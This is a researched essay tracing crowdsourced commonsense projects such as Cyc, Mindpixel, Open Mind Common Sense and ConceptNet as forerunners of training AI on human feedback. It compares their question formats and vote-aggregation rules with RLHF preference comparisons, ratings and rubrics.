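# Crowdsourced commonsense projects as forerunners of training AI on human feedback

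## The four commonsense projects and how human feedback trains AI today

Crowdsourced commonsense projects tried to give computers everyday knowledge by collecting small statements of it from large numbers of people. The best known are Mindpixel and Open Mind Common Sense, which both opened to volunteers on the web in 2000, and ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases that researchers first extracted from Open Mind's sentences. Cyc, an older project, had pursued the same goal since 1984 with a paid staff. Since 2017 AI developers have again gathered human judgments in bulk, this time to train models to behave as people want. Their best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both periods, developers put small questions to many people, combined the answers and gave the result to a machine, which is why the older projects can be treated as forerunners. The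 strength of the comparison depends on what each project collected and how it used the answers.

### What machines were missing

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows and seldom says, such as that people sleep at night. In *CYC* (1995), Douglas Lenat, the former Stanford researcher who founded Cyc, points out that a person has to be awake to eat, that you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Even children's encyclopedias leave such things out. Lenat described the work of writing them down as automating the "white space in documents", meaning everything an author assumes the reader already knows.

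The gap mattered because understanding ordinary language takes commonsense knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, even though the grammar is the same. A translator working into Japanese, which has no single word for liquid water, has to know that water going into a teakettle is cold and water coming out after the whistle is hot. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, but that a few facts about police and teakettles made them trivial.

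A program needed those facts to read, so it could not pick them up by reading. Lenat saw the same problem in machine learning, because he thought learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. In the early 1980s, he proposed writing roughly a million statements by hand, then letting automatic reading and learning take over from the mid-1990s.

Chris McKinstry, the Canadian programmer who founded Mindpixel, saw much the same choice. In *Chris McKinstry Replies*, which timothy posted on the technology site Slashdot in July 2000, he said that either somebody had to write a "magic" program that learned from the world as a child does, or people had to type in all the data. The cognitive scientist Robert French had argued in 1990 that some questions draw on the whole of normal human experience, so a machine without a human life and body would always fail a strict Turing test, in which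 a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. McKinstry (2002), in *Millionth Mindpixel Created Today!*, replied that a large enough body of statements, each checked by people, could approximate that experience.

Lenat's premise about machine learning has not held up. Large language models acquired most of this knowledge by learning to predict text, without first being given a million hand-written statements, and current models routinely handle sentences like the one about the police. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues still want a successor to Cyc, but in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) they grant that language models do very well on tasks that need knowledge about the world. They object that this knowledge is implicit, which makes it difficult to guarantee how and when a model will use it. The main argument for a curated store is now that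 people can check and trust what it contains.

Cyc's developers decided what counted as common sense by relying on what they could safely assume everyone knew. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) applies to AI a stricter definition from the researchers Whiting and Watts. Under their definition, a statement is common sense if nearly everyone in a population agrees with it and people also predict that agreement correctly. Whiting and Watts drew their data from 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, who rated statements in September 2022. Of the four older projects, Mindpixel came nearest to measuring common sense this way, since it recorded how many people agreed with each statement, though it did not ask them to predict what others would say.

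### The four projects

Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the work moved to a company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. Cyc stores knowledge as assertions, which are individual statements in formal logic. Trained employees known as ontologists wrote most of them by hand. Lenat reported that by 1995 a person-century of work had produced about a million assertions covering roughly 100,000 concepts. In 1986 he had estimated that the finished system would need at least 250,000 rules. Later totals are at least a hundred times that figure. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* gives 25 million, and Liu's *Cyc*, a critical obituary for the project from 2025, gives 30 million. Lenat thought such counts were misleading, and he had a point, because one general rule that professions seldom overlap can replace a million separate statements such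 as "surgeons are rarely masons".

Cyc relied mostly on a small trained staff to do the work that the other projects asked of the public. It also lasted longest as a business. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a company named Lucid that was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, with a chain of reasoning to justify each choice. Liu concludes that the system had still not reached intellectual maturity after 40 years. That seems fair by Lenat's own standard, since he expected automatic learning to replace hand entry within about a decade.

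McKinstry launched Mindpixel on 6 July 2000 while working as a telescope operator in Chile. Visitors to the site typed in one-line statements, called "mindpixels" after the dots that make up a picture, and judged other people's statements true or false. In return they received shares in the venture. Kushner (2008) recounts in *Like Minds*, a *Wired* feature, that McKinstry thought about a billion mindpixels would add up to a working digital mind. By his own account, McKinstry had made an earlier attempt in 1995, gathering some 450,000 items through a web form that emailed him each entry.

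Figures for Mindpixel's size vary because they count different things at different dates. A press release that Molloy (2001) forwarded to a mailing list in *Is GAC Friendly?* gives nearly 40,000 members, more than 355,000 items and nearly 8 million individual judgments as of June 2001. ("GAC", for Generic Artificial Consciousness, was the artificial personality that the answers were supposed to form.) A few days later, McKinstry (2001) wrote in *GAC* that a little over 50,000 items, or about one in seven, had each been judged by at least 20 people. The title of his August 2002 post announces the millionth mindpixel. Kushner's final figure of roughly 1.5 million submissions is the easiest to misread, because a submission was only a typed sentence until other people had judged it. The closing date is also uncertain. According to the press release, data collection was planned to run until 2010,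 but the date usually given for the end is December 2005.

Push Singh, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced Open Mind Common Sense in September 2000, two months after Mindpixel. He worked on it with David Stork, a researcher at Stanford. Contributors supplied facts in plain English, such as that every person is younger than their mother. Kushner counts more than 700,000 submissions in a little over five years. Slashdot's *(Artificial) Mind Meld* (2000) reported a plan to link the two projects' databases so that each could use what the other collected, but the partnership McKinstry hoped for never came about.

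Singh and McKinstry disagreed about what the data was for. McKinstry wanted to train a neural network on it, an idea Singh called "clearly ridiculous" in 2000. In July 2002, McKinstry sent Singh a paper on statistical language models. Singh replied that such methods were still too weak to learn complex things and that the field was missing the right learning component. His assessment was reasonable for 2002, but McKinstry was closer to right about the general direction, although the models that eventually worked learned from ordinary text on a scale that no volunteer project could have supplied.

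ConceptNet began as a way to make Open Mind's sentences usable by programs. Its builders turned sentences into links between words or phrases, so that a statement about knives became a "used for" link from "knife" to "cutting". Later versions added other sources. ConceptNet's description of itself lists the crowdsourced dictionary Wiktionary, guessing games such as Verbosity that produce facts as a by-product of play, and expert-made resources such as the lexical database WordNet. By 2017 the network had more than 21 million links, according to *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017). Only some of those links came from volunteers who meant to teach a computer common sense, so the total is a poor measure of how productive Open Mind was.

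ConceptNet was still receiving over 250,000 queries a day in April 2019, according to Speer (2021) on the *ConceptNet blog*, who also reported the addition of 18,747 facts in Japanese. Robyn Speer maintained the network at Luminoso, a company that sells text-analysis software. On leaving in April 2021, Speer wrote that ConceptNet would continue at a new address.

McKinstry, who ran Mindpixel alone, and Singh, who led Open Mind, both died early in 2006. Cyc, however, had a company to continue the project when Lenat died in August 2023.

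| Project | Years active | Who supplied the judgments | Unit collected | Size at dated points | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 1984 to the present | Trained employees (ontologists) | Assertion in formal logic | About 1 million in 1995 (Lenat); 25 million by 2023 (Digital Watch); 30 million by 2025 (Liu) | The full knowledge base, under restricted access; OpenCyc, a public version with a small fraction of it |
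| Mindpixel | July 2000 to about December 2005 | Web volunteers, nearly 40,000 by June 2001 | One-line statement with true/false votes | Over 355,000 in June 2001 (Molloy); 1 million in August 2002 (McKinstry); about 1.5 million in all (Kushner) | Fragments, including items in a psychology experiment of 2008 |
| Open Mind Common Sense | From September 2000 | Web volunteers | Sentence in plain English | Over 700,000 after five-plus years (Kushner) | Its statements, inside ConceptNet |
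| ConceptNet | From the early 2000s; version 5.8 in 2020 | Open Mind's volunteers, Wiktionary's editors, game players, dictionary experts | Link between two words or phrases | Over 21 million links in 2017 (Speer, Chin and Havasi) | The network and the software to query it |

### How human feedback trains a model

RLHF starts with a model that can already write, because it has learned to predict a very large body of text. Such a model has absorbed much of the knowledge Lenat wanted to type in, but it has no tendency to use that knowledge as a person would like. If asked a question, it may continue with three more, because its training text includes lists of questions. The present form of RLHF dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in which people compared short clips of simulated robots and video games. Developers then applied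 the method, which has four steps, to language.

1. The developer gives the model a prompt, say a request to explain a tax form to a teenager, and samples two or more answers. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. An annotator, a person whom the developer has engaged to judge outputs, reads the answers and marks the better one. This is a preference comparison. Annotators usually follow written instructions about what "better" means, and they need not be able to write a good answer themselves.
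3. The developer fits a reward model to many such comparisons. This is a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until the answers people preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the first model toward answers that score well. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for text somewhat like the text that annotators judged.

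The reward model makes RLHF practical because training may involve far more answers than any workforce could read, and the model scores all of them in the annotators' place. It also gives each human judgment a wider effect. A vote in Mindpixel applied only to the statement being judged, whereas a vote on one pair of answers in RLHF helps set the scores of answers that no person will ever see. Any errors in the votes affect those scores too.

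RLHF is one form of value learning, in which a machine infers what people want or approve of from evidence instead of being given hand-written goals. That evidence can be comparisons, what people do, or what they say they want. The older projects mostly asked people what is true, but Mindpixel's database held questions about conduct as well as arithmetic. In *Action Dynamics Reveal Parallel Competition in Decision Making*, a psychology experiment published in 2008, McKinstry, Dale and Spivey put 11 Mindpixel questions to 141 college-age participants. All of them said that a person should brush their teeth every day, and 60 percent said that murder is sometimes justifiable. McKinstry had also planned to record an emotional rating for every item, which would have made the database even more like a record of what people like and dislike.

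### What developers use beside human comparisons

Human comparisons are no longer the only training signal, and for some skills they are not the main one. When a program can check an answer, developers use the result of that check to train the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it rewarded its model for mathematical answers that matched a known result and for code that passed tests. A later stage of the same training added reward models based on preferences, to make the model helpful and harmless on requests with no checkable answer.

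Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, fall between writing a proof that a program can check and writing a poem that only taste can judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these tasks with a rubric for each prompt, which lists criteria such as whether the answer mentions a certain drug interaction. A language model checks the answer against the list, and the result becomes the reward.

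Another route is to write general principles and have a model apply them. In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a long statement of the character and conduct it wants from them. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to write training examples and to rank possible answers. That ranking is AI feedback, in which a model makes the same kind of comparison as a human annotator.

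People still write the principles, choose the problems, and decide what a good rubric contains or which model may draft one. But fewer people do this work than annotate for RLHF, and they have more training and work at a more general level than an annotator choosing between two paragraphs. In that respect, part of current practice is closer to Cyc, with its small staff of rule-writers, than to Mindpixel.

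### Three meanings of "precursor"

The claim that the commonsense projects were precursors of training on human feedback can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Calling the commonsense projects forerunners of training on human feedback can mean that both faced the same problem. The machine needs something that is in people's heads and not in a form it can use directly, so people have to be asked for it in pieces small enough to answer. The commonsense projects mostly collected beliefs about the world, while human feedback training collects approval and disapproval. Whether that difference is deep depends on what happens when people disagree. Disagreement over how many legs a spider has suggests that somebody has made a mistake, but people may disagree over whether a reply is too blunt without anyone being mistaken.

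Calling the projects forerunners can mean that they used the same methods as human feedback training: the form of the question, the number of people who answer each one, the rule for combining their answers, and the checks that catch careless respondents. The four projects need separate comparisons here. Cyc's ontologists, who wrote logic, have little in common with annotators. Mindpixel's requirement of 20 judges per item resembles the practice of labeling projects, and McKinstry's stated purpose is an even closer match. He wrote in 2001 that the collected answers would serve as a "fitness test for humanness", a standard for rewarding and punishing an evolving program at machine speed. A reward model does a similar job, although McKinstry described this as a plan and did not report a system trained that way.

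"Forerunner" can also mean that the people who built RLHF knew the earlier work and took something from it. Even close resemblance cannot establish this, because two groups with the same problem may well arrive at the same solution. Establishing it takes a citation, a reused dataset, or a person who moved from one field to the other. ConceptNet is the most promising place to look, since its data remained public and researchers in language processing were still building on it in 2019. McKinstry's fitness test appeared in a mailing-list post, and linking it to the 2017 work would need direct evidence.

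## What people were asked to do

A person can type a fact from memory, complete a sentence, vote on someone else's statement or choose between two paragraphs. Each format elicits different information from the same person. The older projects tried most of them, and the fact that a fork is used for eating can illustrate each one.

### Why developers had to ask

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation tend to leave out what is obvious or irrelevant. In *ConceptNet 3*, Havasi, Speer and Alonso use this observation to argue for asking volunteers for commonsense facts. Someone who says "I bought groceries" is unlikely to add that they paid with money, unless something about the payment was surprising. People also learn most of these background facts long before they can write. Programs that gather facts from text therefore miss many of the most basic ones, and Havasi and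 colleagues thought a person would have to check the facts the programs found.

Vanderwende (2005), in *Volunteers Created the Web*, disputed part of this. Much common sense consists of default assumptions, and writers do mention a default when something departs from it. A reader can infer from "A bat is the only mammal that can truly fly" that bats fly and that most mammals do not. Saying that a burn "luckily didn't leave a scar" implies that burns often leave scars. Vanderwende, a researcher at Microsoft, built a program that looked for grammatical signs of this kind, such as the phrase "the Greeks knew that", and rewrote the information they marked as plain statements.

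The program's statements were true more often than they were useful. One judge rated a sample of 300 from 1 to 5, and they averaged 4.83 for truth, compared with 4.28 for statements by Open Mind's volunteers. They averaged 2.4 for generality, compared with the volunteers' 3.26. A typical example is "Some brown seeds are rich in veratrine." Both results are probably due to the program's use of dictionary definitions, though ratings from a single judge are weak evidence. Vanderwende also found very few of the extracted statements word for word on the web, which supports the premise that people seldom write such things down.

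Both sides were partly right, because text rarely states the obvious but is full of traces of it. Today's language models can use all those traces together, including the many that nobody wrote a rule for. No program could do that in 2000, so asking people was the practical choice.

### One fact in five formats

The table gives the fork fact in each project's style. The wordings are illustrations, not entries copied from the databases.

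| Format | What the person did | The fork fact |
|---|---|---|
| Logical axiom (Cyc) | Wrote it in formal logic | `(typePrimaryFunction Fork Eating instrument)` |
| Free text (Open Mind) | Read a short story about a dinner and typed whatever came to mind | "People eat with forks" |
| Template (Open Mind) | Filled in "A fork is for ___" | "eating" |
| True or false (Mindpixel) | Voted on another person's statement | "A fork is used for eating": true |
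| Labeled link (ConceptNet) | Nothing further; a program converted the sentence | fork → UsedFor → eat |

A Cyc ontologist first had to decide which kind of fork was meant. The public version of Cyc has a concept named "Fork_SilverwarePiece", and ConceptNet's entry for the noun, *en fork (n)*, links to it. The ontologist then needed a relation. In a file of converted Cyc data hosted by SWI-Prolog, a programming-language project, the relation "typePrimaryFunction" links a kind of thing to a kind of event and specifies the thing's role in that event. For example, the computer game Darkstone is the instrument in the event of playing a computer game. On the same pattern, a fork would be the instrument of eating, not the food or the eater.

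Writing in logic requires decisions that people can avoid in ordinary speech. Cycorp's *Upper CYC Ontology flat file* (1997), a public list of Cyc's most general concepts, defines "a few days" as 2 to 10 days and "a few seconds" as 2 to 30. It excludes beds from household appliances because a bed has no moving parts. It describes "agent" as very hard to define precisely, then spends a paragraph on why Fred, and not Fred's left hand, writes an essay. A program can reason from definitions like these because every term has a fixed place. But the format includes no evidence about other people, such as how many English speakers would agree with the ontologist who chose ten days as the upper limit of "a few days".

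Free text is far easier for contributors to provide. In *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, Open Mind's founder, Singh (2002), described a site with about 25 activities, such as describing a photograph or listing objects that often appear together. One activity showed a two-sentence story in which Bob has a cold and goes to the doctor. Contributors wrote that Bob wanted to feel better, that a stethoscope is a piece of medical equipment and that a sneezing person is probably sick. A story about dinner would lead contributors to mention the fork in the same way, along with napkins, hunger and much else that no designer had thought to ask about.

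Volunteers word the same fact in many ways, and a program then has to recognize that they all mean the same thing. Singh had considered using Cyc's language to avoid this, but could not expect the public to learn it. A "canonical English", with exactly one permitted sentence for each idea, seemed nearly as unappealing for volunteers.

A template removes most of that work. "A fork is for ___" sets the relation in advance, so the program can record whatever fills the blank as a purpose. But a template can collect only the relations that its designers thought of, and it doesn't separate typical answers from odd ones. "Eating", "picking up food" and "poking your brother" would all go into the database as things a fork is for, with nothing to mark eating as the usual purpose.

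Mindpixel asked people to judge whether statements were true or false. The project's own description, which Angelica (2001) passed on to a mailing list in *RE*, includes the example that swimming in ski pants is difficult. The votes show how far people agree, which a single axiom or typed sentence does not. False statements are also useful in this format. "A fork is used for drinking soup" is as good a mindpixel as a true statement, because people can agree that it is false. Volunteers who supplied knowledge to Open Mind seldom wrote down what is not true, and only 1.8 percent of the English links in ConceptNet 3 are negative.

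A true/false vote doesn't record the structure of a sentence. A program that has only the sentence and its votes cannot tell that the fork is a tool and eating is an activity. A vote of "false" also doesn't include a reason, so a voter who was thinking of bicycle forks looks the same as one who misread the sentence. Neither limitation was a problem for McKinstry, because his planned fitness test for a learning program needed only the answers.

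ConceptNet at first used sentences people had already given to Open Mind, without asking anyone a new question. Its program compared each sentence with a list of patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by "is used for" and a verb phrase. It then simplified the two phrases by deleting punctuation and common words, cutting each remaining word to its stem and sorting the stems alphabetically. "An endangered species of plant" becomes "endang plant speci". "A fork is used for eating" becomes a UsedFor link from "fork" to "eat", and so does any rewording that fits one of the patterns. A program could then count the sentences from different people that produced the same link.

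This treatment discards the distinctions that the Cyc ontologist worked to put in. ConceptNet's *en eating* entry lists a spoon, a fruit, a mouth and a kitchen table among the things "used for eating". The same link covers the tool, the food and the place where the meal is eaten. The entry for "fork" likewise lists chess, computer science and cycling among the word's contexts. Havasi and colleagues deliberately grouped phrases together because they found that this suited ordinary language, where word senses are not marked. They also kept a reference from each link to the original sentence, so people can still check what the contributor wrote.

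Even a clean link doesn't specify in what sense it is true. A later project at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics gives separate scores for whether a statement is plausible, typical, remarkable or salient. One of ConceptNet's statements about forks and eating gets 0.69 for plausible and 0.73 for salient, but only 0.03 for typical. The last number must be a mistake, since nearly all table forks are for eating. The distinctions are sound, though, and none of the older formats made them. A contributor who votes "true" may mean that the statement could hold, that it usually holds, or just that it sounds familiar.

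### What Open Mind learned from its contributors

By the time of Singh's report, about 8,000 people had supplied roughly 400,000 pieces of knowledge. The team sorted these with some 90 text patterns, but about a third of the pieces matched none of them. Singh found that material from templates was often clearer and easier to process. The site still accepted free text because the team worried that templates alone would gather "only a tiny slice" of what people could express. That worry was reasonable in 2002, because researchers disagreed about what common sense consists of, and contributors writing freely might have shown them.

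Templates, however, worked better for building a database. Many of the patterns ConceptNet 3 used to convert sentences into database entries were the fill-in-the-blank templates from Open Mind's website, and Havasi and colleagues credit the predictable sentences these produced for the reliability of the conversion. A sister project that opened in Brazil in 2005 collected all its statements through templates.

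Contributors also drifted away from common sense toward facts learned at school. Vanderwende quotes an early evaluation by Open Mind's team in which about 47 percent of statements were general, like "Birds often make nests out of grass", and 16 percent were specific facts, like "Eritrea is part of Africa". Havasi and colleagues report that in the same evaluation, 84 percent of the statements were within the reach of a high school student. These figures are compatible because school geography is common knowledge in one sense, but it isn't so obvious that people would find it insulting to be told.

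Grice's observation may explain the drift. People facing an empty text box still try to be informative, and "people have heads" does not seem informative. A template such as "A fork is for ___" makes it clear that an obvious answer is expected.

The site encouraged sentences that "even a child could understand", which kept the grammar manageable but steered people toward the words with the most meanings. "Fork", for example, has at least half a dozen senses, while "stethoscope" has one. Singh's examples of ambiguity include "president", who may run a country or a company, and "The chicken is ready to eat", which can mean that the chicken is cooked or that it is hungry. Singh's program tried to settle such cases by replacing the ambiguous phrase with a longer one and comparing the surrounding words with pages from a search engine. Singh reported that this was far from perfect, and that it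 worked less well for sentences like the one about the chicken than for single words.

*Collecting commonsense experiences* (Singh and Barry, 2003) presented a successor site on which volunteers told and explained stories. The first site had yielded mostly separate assertions. The team now wanted knowledge of how events usually unfold, such as what happens between sitting down in a restaurant and paying the bill, and a template with a single blank could not capture that.

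Comparing the Portuguese and English collections provided evidence on format. ConceptNet 3 raised the score of a link each time another person independently entered a sentence that reduced to it. The Brazilian project was younger and much smaller, with over 160,000 statements, yet its links tended to have higher scores. The top Portuguese statement, that people sleep when they are tired, came from 318 different users, compared with 101 for the top English statement, that dogs are a kind of animal.

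Havasi and colleagues suggest that templates may have made the Portuguese statements match more often. That is likely, since two people completing the same sentence have far fewer ways to differ than two people writing their own. But this was not an experiment, and the two sites had different contributors. A site that shows one template more often than others will also collect more copies of that template's obvious answer. Because the number of matching entries depends partly on how much the question allowed answers to vary, 318 matches do not make the Brazilian statement three times as certain as the one about dogs.

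### From writing statements to judging them

Writing a statement requires recall, while judging one requires only recognition. What people recall first is informative. Asked about forks, most people would mention eating long before they mentioned that forks conduct heat. Judging is quicker and can cover much that people would never think to say, but judges can respond only to the statements they are shown. If nobody writes a statement about forks, more voters will not supply the missing knowledge.

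Mindpixel combined the two tasks by requiring contributors to judge 20 statements by others before they could submit one of their own. Open Mind's later site, Open Mind Commons, also generated some of the content automatically. It searched for concepts that had many links in common and used facts about one to suggest possible facts about the other. If spoons and forks shared enough links, and the database listed kitchen drawers as a place to find spoons, the site could show visitors a question about whether forks might be found there too. If the database had fewer facts of some type about forks than about similar things, the site could also show a blank to fill in.

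In RLHF this division of labor is nearly complete, with the model writing and people judging. To the person answering, the task looks much like the one Havasi and colleagues gave their visitors, though they wanted the answers for extending a database and a modern developer wants them for changing how the model writes.

Judging is especially useful when people know what they want but cannot produce it. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues used about 900 comparisons between short clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Hardly anyone could have steered the robot through a backflip by hand or written a formula for a good one, but people could see which of two attempts came closer.

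### The formats that train models

Developers still ask people to write. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write example answers, called demonstrations, to some of the prompts for InstructGPT. As with Open Mind's free text, the annotator decides what to include, and a demonstration can contain things the model would never have produced. Demonstrations are slow to write, however, and their quality is limited by the annotator's ability. Different wordings of the same idea are mostly no longer a problem, because a language model can learn from a paragraph without anyone first reducing it to links.

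For the next stage of training, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, six from four answers and 36 from nine. Other developers ask about one pair at a time and also ask how much better the preferred answer is. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had annotators say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better.

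A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not why. Suppose someone asks a model what a fork is for. One answer is "eating", and another adds a paragraph about table manners. Both are true, so the annotator has to choose on some other ground, perhaps length, tone, or a guess about who was asking. The comparison also doesn't show whether either answer was good, because the annotator may have been choosing between two bad ones.

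Mindpixel's kind of question, such as whether a fork is used for eating, can be settled from the statement alone, at least once it is clear which fork is meant. The modern question of which answer is "better" requires a second answer to compare with and a purpose. Developers can change that purpose in the written instructions without changing the format. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders and followed the instructions both times.

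With a rating scale, annotators judge one answer at a time, for instance by scoring how good it is from 1 to 7. Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that every answer to a prompt was poor, and developers can ask for separate ratings of accuracy, clarity or length. However, one annotator's 5 may be another's 6, and the scores alone don't show this.

Cyc's developers met a version of this problem decades earlier. At first they attached a numerical certainty to every assertion. Lenat explains that nobody knows whether the right figure is 0.99982, so people start adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule narrowly override another. With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable. Cyc's developers replaced most of the numbers with plain statements that one assertion is more likely than another. AI developers today are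 drawn to comparisons over ratings for much the same reason.

With rubrics, people again do some of the work by writing. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for what a good reply to each conversation should contain or avoid. The 5,000 conversations have more than 48,000 criteria in total, each worth a number of points. A rubric records reasons that a preference comparison leaves out. It shares the template's weakness, however, because a reply gets no points for a merit that no physician thought to list.

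### When ratings and comparisons conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether rating answers individually and comparing them in pairs produce the same preferences. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers, and separately collected choices between pairs of the same answers. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choices about 60 percent of the time, both for human annotators and for a language model doing the same job. The scale may explain some of the disagreement, since two answers can get the same score even when one looks better beside the other. But people also gave higher ratings to denser answers, while favoring accuracy in direct comparisons.

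Psychologists knew of similar reversals long before. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two secondhand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more on average for the intact one ($24 against $20), while people who saw both offered more for the bigger one ($27 against $19). Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another number.

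The same explanation fits the answers that Bansal and colleagues studied. An annotator can see at a glance that an answer is very detailed, but errors are harder to spot when the annotator sees only that answer. They become much easier to spot when another answer beside it contradicts them.

But comparisons can make judges more susceptible to superficial features. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested language models as judges by giving weaker answers superficial features that the judges liked. The verdict flipped in about 35 percent of cases when the judge compared two answers, but in only 9 percent when it scored each answer separately. Comparing two answers draws attention to whatever differs between them, whether that is an error or merely a more confident tone. These judges were models, so the figures may not apply to people.

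The format also affects which model appears to be best. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on comparisons and another on ratings, then tested both. The model trained on comparisons did better when the test used comparisons, but had no advantage when the test used ratings. A developer who uses the same format for training and testing may therefore be measuring, in part, how well the model has adapted to that format.

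## How many answers become one score

Suppose 20 people read the statement "Soup is a meal", and 15 vote "true" while five vote "false". A developer then needs an aggregation rule to turn the 20 answers into one stored value. Mindpixel's rule gives 0.5, and ConceptNet 3's gives 11. If the same people instead choose between a "yes" answer and a "no" answer and split the same way, a modern reward model learns to score "yes" about 1.10 higher than "no". The rules differ mainly in how they treat the five dissenting votes.

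### Shares and tallies in the older projects

In July 2001 a critic on a mailing list objected to Mindpixel's true/false format. The critic thought that a score with hard edges would be no use for improving a program step by step, since it would not reward small gains. McKinstry replied that people voted true or false, but the database stored a continuous value from −1 to 1, which depended on the probability that a person would answer "true". He didn't give the formula in that message. The obvious one is

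value = 2p − 1

where p is the share of people who voted "true". Unanimous agreement gives 1, unanimous rejection gives −1 and an even split gives 0. For the soup statement p is 0.75, so the value is 0.5.

McKinstry justified his minimum of 20 people per item by the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. The theorem doesn't set a minimum of 20, and 20 votes leave considerable uncertainty. The standard error for soup, the typical distance between a sample's result and the result of asking everyone, is 2 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 0.19, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. Halving the standard error would take 80 people.

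The bell curve is also least accurate when votes are nearly unanimous, as they are for most commonsense statements. If all 20 people vote "true", the formula gives a standard error of zero. But even if 14 percent of the population disagreed, a sample of 20 would still be unanimous about one time in 20.

McKinstry wrote in the same exchange that more than 350,000 items already had their 20 judgments each. He also gave a count of a little over 50,000 at about that time, which is easier to believe because visitors kept adding new statements, and each started with no votes.

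In ConceptNet 3, as Havasi and colleagues describe it, a statement started with a score of 1, for the person who entered it. Each independent repeat added a point, and visitors to Open Mind Commons could raise or lower the score by one. Soup, with 15 votes for and 5 against, would get 1 + 15 − 5 = 11. A statement with ten upvotes and no downvotes would also get 11, so the score doesn't show that a quarter of the voters on soup objected.

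When the site used statements to draw analogies, it gave each one a weight that grew with the logarithm of its score. Havasi and colleagues don't specify the exact function. If it was ln(1 + score), a statement from one person would have a weight of 0.7, the soup statement 2.5, and the top English statement, which 101 people entered, 4.6. The top statement would then have less than seven times the weight of a statement entered once. Discounting repeats was sensible, since their number depended partly on the prompts.

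Negative numbers meant different things in the two projects. If 15 of the 20 people had voted "false", Mindpixel would have stored −0.5, which is useful evidence that most people reject the statement. ConceptNet 3 would have arrived at −9 and stopped using the statement for analogies, as it did with any statement that scored zero or below. Havasi and colleagues found that such scores usually belonged to nonsense like "A garage is for asdfghjkl". They recorded negation separately, as a "polarity" of 1 or −1, so "People don't want to be hurt" could be a negative statement with a high score. One weakness of the tally was that a single downvote took a new statement to zero, so one visitor could remove it from use.

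In ConceptNet 5, which drew on many more sources, Speer and colleagues weighted combinations of sources, such as a contributor together with the parser that turned the contributor's sentence into a link. They could then attribute a bad link to the parser without marking down the contributor, or the reverse. To measure how strongly two terms were connected, they added up the weights of all the links between them. This sum is no longer a count of people who agree, since Wiktionary alone supplied 18.1 million of the 21 million links and some others came from OpenCyc.

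Cyc accepted an assertion when an ontologist judged it to be right, without any vote, so McKinstry dismissed its rules as "conjecture". He thought a large group of average people would produce better data than a few experts if the statistics were done properly. His own statistics were very simple, though, since a share of the votes counts careful and careless voters equally.

### Estimating who is reliable

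A better method for some purposes had existed since 1979. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the correct entry. The problem looks circular. With the true answers in hand, one could count each observer's mistakes, and with the error rates in hand, one could work out the most likely true answers. Their method alternates between the two:

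1. Start with a guess at the true answer to every item, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how often each person gives each possible answer when a given answer is true.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure. It is still in use for data labeling, and the documentation for Toloka's software library *crowdkit* describes the same two alternating steps.

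The method can give a very different answer from Mindpixel's for soup. If each of the 20 people is right 75 percent of the time, and "true" and "false" were equally likely beforehand, each "true" vote multiplies the odds that soup is a meal by three and each "false" vote divides them by three. With ten more "true" votes than "false" ones, the odds are 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to 1. Mindpixel's 0.5 represents a divided public, while this calculation gives near certainty and implies that five people were mistaken.

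The result can also go against the majority. Suppose answers to other items show that the five dissenters are right 95 percent of the time and the other 15 people only 55 percent. The odds are then about 120,000 to 1 that the statement is false.

If all voters are equally reliable, the odds that a statement is true depend only on the number of "true" votes minus the number of "false" votes. ConceptNet 3 used this difference as its score, which makes sense if each statement is either true or false and people vote independently. Mindpixel's share of "true" votes makes more sense if the aim is to measure what people think. Dogs are a kind of animal whatever the voters say, but the question about soup probably has no correct answer apart from people's opinions.

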